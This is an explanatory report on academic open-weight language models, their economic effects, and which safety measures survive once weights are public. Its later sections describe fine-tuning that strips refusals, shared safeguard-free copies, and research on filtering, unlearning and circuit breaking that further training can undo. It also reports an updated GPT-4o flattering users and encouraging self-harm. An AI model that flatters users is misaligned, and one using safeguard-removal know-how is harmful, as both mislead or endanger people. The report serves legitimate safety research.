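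Ai2 caught up when it released Olmo 3, whose training software builds on GRPO. Ettinger and colleagues report that their improvements made reinforcement learning four times as fast, and they extended it from mathematics and instruction following to coding and general chat. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter assistant scored 0.9% on AIME 2025, while Olmo 3.1 Think, which is the same size, scored 78.1%. Training on checkable answers can't alone explain the difference, because OLMo 2 had some too. The newer model also learned from long worked examples of reasoning and from preference pairs. The good answers in those pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the bad ones from a much smaller Qwen3 model, so Ai2 relied on a company's open weights to improve its own model.

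Companies have borrowed from Ai2 in turn. *Instella* (2025) describes a family of fully open 3-billion-parameter models that the chip maker AMD trained from scratch on its own MI300X chips, using an adapted version of Ai2's OLMo training code.

Ai2's latest releases are mostly small or specialised. Olmo Hybrid, from March 2026, replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running summary of the text. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid needed about half as much training data as earlier models in some cases. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, presents a 4-billion-parameter research agent that learned entirely in simulated search environments.

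The chip maker Nvidia provides $77 million of the $152 million in funding for Ai2's main open-model project. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that share held for Olmo 3, whose final run cost $2.75 million, the whole project would have cost about $15 million.

### Pythia, Marin and Apertus as research instruments

Some academic models are more useful for research on models than for answering questions. EleutherAI built Pythia, a set of models released in 2023, for such research. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile with one recipe, with copies saved at many points during training. Researchers can therefore compare models of different sizes while holding the data constant. Stability AI, which had paid for Stable Diffusion, also provided the computing for Pythia.

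EleutherAI and others later added PolyPythias, which repeat the training of each of the smaller models nine times from different random starting points, so that researchers can tell a real effect from a chance result of a single run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia, PolyPythias and other models, and found that models of different designs go through the same phases as they learn.

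Researchers still use Pythia, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) studies it alongside Olmo 3. But Pythia's largest model scores at about chance on MMLU and handles only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it is unsuitable for studying reasoning or long texts. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents a successor with 1,707 checkpoints across five models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, each of which handles 64,000 tokens. The smallest takes about a day to pre-train on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which many university groups could manage. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, so small experiments on this suite may be a good guide to somewhat larger ones.

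Marin, led by Percy Liang at Stanford, makes its research process public as well as its products. The team announces experiments before running them and reports those that fail. The log of its 32-billion-parameter model, released in late 2025, records sudden jumps in the loss, several failed repairs, and a mid-training change to the attention layers that worked. Companies seldom publish such failures, so others repeat them. Google supplies the computing power through a programme that gives researchers free use of its TPU chips.

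The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The first version, released in September 2025, came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. The developers use only openly available data, and if a website's owner now tells crawlers to stay away, they also remove its pages from older crawls. Apertus is therefore a large-scale test of how good a model can be when its developers respect such objections.

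CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Xu and colleagues trained the small original model on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more, and added support for images and sound and an optional mode for step-by-step reasoning. They published a checkpoint after each main stage of post-training, so researchers can find out which stage introduced a behaviour. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but users must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading them. There is also Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models.

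Apertus is largely publicly funded. It runs on the state-funded Alps supercomputer, and the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, supports the project from 2025 to 2028. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* page lists the telecommunications company Swisscom as a strategic partner.

Studies often combine these models with commercial ones. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) uses Pythia, Apertus and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Other studies need access to the training data. Ai2 cites an Oxford researcher who used Olmo to show that the frequency of a name in the training data affects whether a model recognises two equivalent facts as the same. Ai2 also says outside groups have used its models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge.

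Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has had four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and over a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, some of which contain personal data. AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because it needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on. These organisations use the weights because they value control and documentation more than the highest benchmark score.

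### How far academic models trail

At equal size, the best academic models can match commercial open-weight models that are some months older. The strongest commercial ones are well ahead. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 Think, from December 2025, with Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba released about eight months earlier. They also tested K2-V2, the predecessor of K2-Horizon, and the first version of Apertus. All scores are percentages.

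| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Apertus 1.0 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (coding) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 26.0 | 37.3 |

Olmo's lead in mathematics is impressive because Ai2 used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba. Its lead on IFBench means less, since Ai2 created that test and trained Olmo on similar kinds of instruction. Olmo was behind in science and coding.

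Apertus 1.0 performed poorly largely because it had no reasoning mode. Version 1.5 has one, which raises the small model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Xu and colleagues also report that this model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including commercial open-weight ones. The 70-billion-parameter model still lags well behind others of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Ibrahim. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told her that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, an estimate consistent with the scores.

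The gap between academic and commercial models is wider among the strongest models because commercial developers release much larger ones. Kimi K3, a commercial model, leads Olmo, an older model, by 36 points on GPQA. It leads K2-Horizon, the strongest recent academic release, by about 11 points on software tool use. Each developer reported its own results, so differences of a point or two mean little.

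Academic groups still make many models, but few of the leading ones. Blankvoort (2025) found in *The role of Big Tech in open-source AI* that universities and similar bodies had produced nearly a third of the models in a European index of open AI. Among the latest models, other developers were far ahead. Lambert expects the gap in post-training to grow. He writes in Interconnects that fully open recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been and are "falling further behind" as laboratories improve their training of agents and their on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model corrects a weaker one's own answers.

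Some groups have stopped competing on general ability. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) set out to build models only for search. Their definition of openness, stricter than most, excludes any model built on weights whose training data is secret. They worked at the University of Waterloo and used a handful of chips for most experiments. They trained a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, from scratch on public data, and it was competitive with rerankers built on commercial open-weight models.

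## How open releases change what companies build, buy and publish

Academic groups make few of the leading models, but their releases can influence even companies that never run their models. Engineers may use a free component instead of writing their own, or read a paper and change what they work on. A company may hire the researchers who wrote it, or buy services from a firm they founded. Free downloads of good models may also lower the price of using any model.

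### Components, ideas and spin-out companies

A free component saves a company work and changes what its engineers compete on. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) point out that much of the infrastructure for hosting open-weight models builds on the same free software, particularly vLLM. Cloud companies that use this software can stand out only through what they add to it.

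The effect of a published result is harder to trace, because several groups often have the same idea at about the same time. Meta's use of DPO is easy to trace because Meta named the method and explained why it chose it. It is harder to tell how much Ai2's publication of Tülu 3 influenced other companies to train models on checkable answers. OpenAI had already announced o1, so companies would probably have trained reasoning models even if Tülu 3 had never been published.

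Some developers of open projects start companies around them. Ray's developers at Berkeley founded Anyscale in 2019. In January 2026 vLLM's developers launched Inferact with $150 million from investors, and TechCrunch reported that SGLang's developers had founded RadixArk, valued at about $400 million. LMArena, which publishes rankings of AI models, raised money the same month at a valuation of $1.7 billion. These sums show that investors expect companies to pay for services built around free software and public rankings, but they don't measure how many already do.

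A spin-out can employ engineers full time to test and repair the public code, as Inferact does for vLLM, but it also has a reason to keep its best improvements for paying customers. Users of vLLM have some protection because the licence lets anyone keep developing the public version. LMArena has a more direct conflict of interest, since it sells evaluation services to the developers whose models it ranks.

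### Do open-weight models lower prices?

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it, but anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model if its licence allows. Nagle and Yue compared sellers on OpenRouter, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many model providers. In 2025, 16 providers offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Among open-weight models, those with more sellers tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

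Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees' work to Kimi and GLM models.

Nagle and Yue think that cheap open-weight models probably hold down the price of closed ones, but they could not rule out other explanations. Prices within each family of models hardly moved during the months they studied. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million. According to the platform's own breakdown in 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) ("OpenRouter annual report"), reuse of cached input accounted for 33% of the fall, moves to cheaper open-weight models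 for 28%, and a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output, for 16%. Most of the fall therefore came from changes in what customers bought and how they used it. Customers who switch to open-weight models save money, but there is little evidence of how much those models save customers who stay with closed ones.

Low prices may not last. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a model's owner, so owners must be expecting later returns. Moonshot's new licence for K3, which requires larger resellers to sign a separate agreement, is consistent with this.

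### Nagle and Yue's study of forgone savings

Nagle and Yue collected daily use and price data for every model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They matched these data to scores on GPQA, LiveCodeBench (a coding test), MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and LMArena. They count a model as open if its weights are public. Closed models cost roughly six times as much per token as open ones, but still accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' GPQA score.

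The economists then asked whether price and test scores could explain this. Among models with the same price and scores, open-weight ones received 63 to 88% less use, depending on the controls. Some estimates were not statistically significant. They stress that this is only a correlation, and a well-known brand or a more reliable service could produce it.

To put a value on the pattern, they simulated customers switching models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open-weight model that was cheaper and scored higher on a particular test, and if they found one, they moved all of the closed model's use to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00.

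Depending on the test and on how they chose among several suitable replacements, spending on OpenRouter fell by 57 to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion a year in forgone savings.

Other estimates of the market's size and of the saving gave a range of $20 billion to $48 billion. Without open-weight models, their users would have paid an estimated $350 million to $1.23 billion more in 2025, so the benefit customers actually received was far smaller than the one they supposedly missed.

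The $24.8 billion is a real saving only if customers care only about the price per token and the score on one test. None of the four tests measures long tasks in which a model uses software tools, as coding agents do. Price per token also differs from cost per task, because some models write far more tokens to reach an answer. Nagle and Yue list other reasons to pay more, including the work of adapting prompts to a new model and the legal backing of an established supplier. They also found that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, so not all of the saving depends on openness. Nagle has an interest in the subject as the Linux Foundation's advising chief economist, and his *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) presents the results as a reason for the foundation to promote open models.

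The 80% figure is well out of date. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, 25 times as many as in the previous year.

| Open-weight models on OpenRouter | Summer 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | About 21% | 73 to 78% |
| Share of spending | About 4% | Just over a quarter |

Closed models thus lost their lead in tokens but still received most of the spending. OpenRouter attributes the change partly to better open-weight models and partly to agents, which send their earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person. By November agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests. Token share therefore partly reflects how often agents resend the same material.

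Academic models account for hardly any of this use. Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company. In 2026, seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models were Chinese. Those seven accounted for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技.

### What routing platforms miss

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in 2025. Its customers chose a platform with hundreds of models, so they are probably more willing than most developers to try an unfamiliar one, which would exaggerate the share of open-weight models. The data also omit purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as large customers often do, and this would exaggerate the share further. Companies that run weights on their own machines are missing too, which would understate it. Nagle and Yue believe that on balance OpenRouter's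 figures overstate the open-weight share, but nobody has the data to check this.

The trend is similar on a second platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, according to Kitson (2026) in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Vercel's customers are also mostly software developers, so the agreement between the two platforms is weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

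Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models, which leaves another large gap. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that the hosting company Fireworks was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customers' customised models in early November. That is more than the total for OpenRouter, the platform on which the best-known estimates depend, which processed about 26 trillion tokens a day across all models in the week of 9 November. Lambert adds that he has not seen Amazon or Microsoft publish figures that separate open-weight from closed models on their clouds.

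### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies of all sizes are adopting the models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They consider this adoption a security risk and propose restrictions.

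Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already told reporters in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, one of 13 models behind its customer service agent (Fortune, 2025).

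Chesky objected to the committees' concern about data, telling Lung, a Bloomberg reporter, in May 2026 that Airbnb gives no data to Chinese companies and also uses American open models. The chairmen later accepted much of this. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports their view that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when Chinese models run on American servers. Airbnb and DoorDash also said they had paid no Chinese developer, so their use would not appear in Alibaba's or Moonshot's sales.

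DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

DoorDash's public statements are less detailed and partly conflict. Co-founder Andy Fang wrote on 6 July that the company's AI code reviewer sends lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, ComplexDiscovery reports. A DoorDash engineering post describes its production reviewer as a pair of Claude models. In the company's test of 105 cases, Kimi K2.6 paired with Claude Fable 5 found the largest share of faults, weighted by severity. The two accounts may describe the system before and after a change. Neither mentions 25 model families, and the company's reply to the inquiry, quoted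 by Quartz (2026), refers only to "American-developed frontier models and open-weight models".

Anysphere's announcement of Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 did not mention that the model was built on Kimi, a Chinese model. This became public after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The company has since documented the model's origin fully. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point and describes two further phases of training, first on mostly code data and then by large-scale reinforcement learning.

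The free base model accounted for about a quarter of the new model's pre-training, according to Cursor employee Lee Robinson (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). Anysphere's arrangement differs from the other two companies'. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

The chairmen's account of the three companies therefore holds up, although many of the figures come from what the companies told them. They call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash had already attracted attention for using Chinese models when the committees wrote to them, and the letter to DoorDash cited Fang's post. So the cases can't show how common such use is among companies that haven't disclosed it. The chairmen also report that Chinese models made up 41% of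 downloads on the leading site for open models over a year, but a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

The Yicai Global opinion piece *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* says that the legal AI company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, and that Thomson Reuters spent a reported $40 million on one based on Qwen. If so, some well-funded companies also prefer to start from someone else's weights.

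### Researchers and results that stay inside companies

Companies also recruit researchers from universities. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. One reason is that universities can rarely offer students the thousands of chips that a large experiment needs.

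A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge that isn't recorded in any licence or list of software. Hiring can therefore spread an academic method in a way that is harder to trace. It can also end a public project if its maintainers leave. Some researchers avoid choosing between academia and industry by holding a post in each. Tri Dao, who led the work on FlashAttention, is a professor at Princeton and chief scientist of Together AI.

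Companies seem to be sharing less knowledge in return. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun a six-month delay on publishing generative AI papers it considered strategically important. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also states that companies increasingly keep findings internal. The paper's own data cover generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025.

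| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five AI companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

These totals show that the companies' papers were influential, but they can't show a decline in publication, because outsiders don't know how many studies the companies finished but didn't publish. Companies also withhold selectively. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish detailed accounts of their methods, and American companies publish a good deal of safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that this research concentrates on testing and adjusting models before release. Only 4% of the companies' safety and reliability papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial use. Outsiders can't study how people use a company's products unless the company shares its records.

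### Scientists use much smaller models

Scientists in other fields mostly use models they can download. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) linked 1,629 large pretrained models of all kinds to 522,248 papers that cite them. The study used a language model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the scientists had run the pretrained model, customised it or only mentioned it, and then corrected for the classifier's errors. The share of all scientific papers that used or customised such a model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to about 1.5% in 2024. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have had open weights.

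The models that scientists use are small. Nearly three-quarters of those they adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and the typical one was three to six years old, depending on the field. By that year the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used, whereas in 2015 the average model they used was 5.4 times as large as the average new one.

Papers that used larger models appeared in more prestigious journals and received more citations, even after the researchers adjusted for field and year. But well-funded laboratories can afford both larger models and more ambitious studies, so model size may not be the cause. The two averages cover different kinds of model. About 62% of scientific use involved vision models, which can be small and still count cells well, while 51% of the models that developers built were language models, so scientists may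 be missing out on less than the title suggests. Between 2020 and 2023, scientists' use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open-weight models, although from a far lower starting point.

### What would count as good evidence

Trišović and colleagues also found that counting every paper that cited a model overstated real adoption by 160% over five years, so for every 100 papers that used a model, the count would have shown 260. In industry, citations can understate adoption, because companies rarely publish a paper each time they adopt a tool. GitHub stars and download counts are poor measures of how much models are used, as they are for vLLM. For example, Airbnb could download Qwen's weights once and use them for 80,000 interactions a day.

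The best evidence that a company uses an open release names the component, version, product and date, and comes from someone who knows the facts and would face consequences for getting them wrong. Meta's undisputed admissions in court about Llama's training data, DoorDash's written answers to Congress and Anysphere's technical report on Composer 2 come close to this standard. A chief executive's remark in an interview is weaker, and a logo on a project's website is weaker still. A company's silence is hardly evidence that it doesn't use a release, since most permissive licences allow private use.

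Showing that a release influenced a company also requires an estimate of what the company would have done without it. DoorDash's estimate of replacement times, a rare example, suggests that the company depends heavily on one Chinese model and only lightly on most of the others. Experiments could give firmer answers. Anysphere could repeat Composer 2's later training from a different base model and compare the results and cost to see how much Kimi's weights had contributed. To test the influence of an academic training method, a company could train two models on the same data with the same amount of computing, one with that method and one with its own. Large developers routinely run such comparisons when choosing a training method but seldom publish them.

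## Which safeguards survive when weights are public

Airbnb runs Qwen on its own servers, so it decides which filters to put around the model. Someone who downloads the same weights to cause harm can leave the filters out. A company that sells access to a closed model uses several safeguards, so a dangerous request that gets past one may still be stopped by another. Downloaded weights include only the safeguards built into them, and users can try to remove those too.

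### The layers around a closed model

During training, the developer may keep hazardous text out of the data, and it teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. It then runs the finished model behind filters, checks who its customers are and looks for patterns of misuse. If something goes wrong, it can replace or withdraw the model.

| Safeguard | Where it is | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | In the weights | Remains, and is the hardest to undo |
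| Training to refuse | In the weights | Remains until someone removes it |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | In the weights | Remains, but further training can reverse it |
| Input and output filters | In the service | Lost, unless the new operator installs some |
| Account checks | In the service | Lost |
| Monitoring for misuse | In the service | Lost |
| Hidden labels on AI-made text and images | Mostly in the service | Lost or removable |
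| Correction and withdrawal | In the service | Lost for copies already downloaded |

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that many standard safety procedures assume the developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use and reverse its release. The framework comes from the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models and has to work without those controls itself.

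Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, publish filters alongside their weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes such tools as valuable but trivial to disable. A bank can use them to keep its assistant well behaved, but a user who wants harmful answers can run the model without them.

Further training can undo a model's refusals. Few people need to do this themselves, because others share the modified models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model copies without safeguards, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken refusals by accident, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents needs to retest the model's safety.

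A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can restore some of the lost safeguards by filtering requests, checking its customers and watching for misuse. This matters most for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own machines. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But each host sets its own rules, and a customer turned away by one can try another.

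### Why a release cannot be reversed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. OpenAI could have published a corrected model, but it would have had no way to make anyone switch.

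A flaw in an open-weight model also spreads to the products built on it. If Moonshot found a fault in Kimi K2.5, Anysphere would itself have to correct Composer 2, which is built on that model. Tse and colleagues note that when many applications share a few base models, one fault can make them all fail together.

The developer of a closed model can still publish its weights later, so waiting is less risky than it would be if both choices were final. Publication also gives attackers unlimited time to break the model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can respond to a new attack by changing its filters or the model, but the safeguards in published weights have to withstand techniques invented after the developer tested them.

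### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

A model can't reveal facts it never learned, and further training has to teach it those facts rather than uncover them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, trained a series of models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the hazardous texts.

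They removed those texts in two stages. First, a program searched every document for technical terms that a language model had collected from research papers on hazardous biology. Nearly 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. Second, a small classifier model trained on 198,184 labelled documents estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous. It could keep a page that advised readers to cover their coughs, even if the page used words from the list. Together, the stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

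The team also tried using the word list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as EleutherAI's Pythia, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DataComp-LM.

To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so the scores measure danger only indirectly. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team made two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other, the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on either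 version.

| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Hazard test, multiple choice (%) | Hazard test, answers rated separately (%) | General ability, average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |

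When each answer was rated separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions. Filtering had little effect on general ability. The strictest filter lowered the average score by half a point, and the apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. But these models were weak, scoring about 45% on MMLU, so the tests might have missed damage to more advanced biology knowledge.

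O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on hazardous papers. They report that the protection held for 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other methods.

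Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research, but it would not be for a determined attacker. The extra training used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, and each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could cheaply run thousands more. They think finding suitable data may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how good that material would have to be. The team also chose its own attacks and expects that others could devise stronger ones.

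### Where filtering fails

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use them if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of hazardous biology papers and put the relevant summary before each question. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered one. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself.

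The researchers prevented this by adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text. The model with both safeguards failed to answer even when given the summary. After further training, though, none of the protected models passed the test.

How much this weakness matters depends on what a model adds to a search. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model may add little, because a person who can give it a search tool could also use the tool directly. But human experts find better answers online than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. The weakness can be useful in a closed model, because the developer could give only trusted biologists access to a database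 of sensitive papers.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts appear in few documents, while a model can learn to be rude, or to go along with a harmful request, from many kinds of text. Cybersecurity is also difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

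Results may also depend on details of the filter. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers seldom say how much they removed, so outsiders can't tell why one filter works and another doesn't. Larger models might also need a stricter filter, because they can learn more from each example, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by teaching models false information about hazardous biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers to include errors and added the altered papers to the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard test, possibly because even incorrect papers made the models more familiar with the subject.

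### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer that finds a gap in its filter after training may have to retrain the model from scratch, which costs millions of dollars for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that tries to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model. The developer collects a "forget" set of hazardous texts and a "retain" set of ordinary ones, then trains the model to perform worse on the forget set while performing as before on the retain set.

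Circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues combined with filtering, does this through the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing a text. In simplified form, training reduces

a × ‖h_new(r) − h_old(r)‖² + b × max(0, cos(h_new(f), h_old(f))).

h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the change, r is a text from the retain set, f is a text from the forget set, and a and b set the balance between the two goals. The first term is zero when ordinary texts produce the same activations as before. The second contains the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations for a hazardous text, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a hazardous text used to produce the activations (3, 4), changing them to (4, −3) would make this term zero, since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, and the later parts of the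 model would receive numbers they can't use.

The formula measures the model only as the developer leaves it. Tamper-resistant training also takes account of what someone might do next. The developer simulates an attack during training and looks for weights θ that minimise

R(θ) + λ × H(A(θ)).

R measures the model's errors on ordinary tasks, A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, H measures the dangerous ability the attack restored, and λ sets how much that ability counts. Ordinary unlearning uses H(θ) instead of H(A(θ)). This matters because two models can do equally badly on a hazard test even though one would relearn the material much faster.

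This objective takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to simulate many attacks during training. It also protects only against attacks similar to the simulated ones, and Casper and colleagues note that each existing method covers a narrow range. Latent adversarial training, a related method, disturbs the activations instead of retraining the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested it together with circuit breaking. They left out a leading method that simulates attacks on the weights, because it needed a lot of compute, was delicate, and in earlier tests had failed under attack and made models less fluent.

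None of these methods has held for long. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods currently withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial training (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026, citing Casper and colleagues). That figure comes from tests by researchers who had not invented the methods. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the gap is smaller than it looks because one step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples.

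The 10,000-step figure for filtering comes from the team that built the filter, so comparing it directly with the figure in the Singapore Consensus would exaggerate filtering's advantage. *Deep Ignorance* provides a fairer comparison because it tested filtering and circuit breaking against the same attacks.

The difference probably arises because unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in place and only blocks the model's access to it. Further training then only has to remove the block, which takes less work than teaching the subject from scratch. Unlearning methods that withstand further training usually also reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss unlearning and call for more investment in it. Casper and colleagues suggest applying such methods for longer, or during the original training, but say that methods applied after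 training may be fundamentally limited.

### Problems that remain

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas. They also checked what developers reported about each area in the documentation for ten popular open-weight model families from 2025, one from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads.

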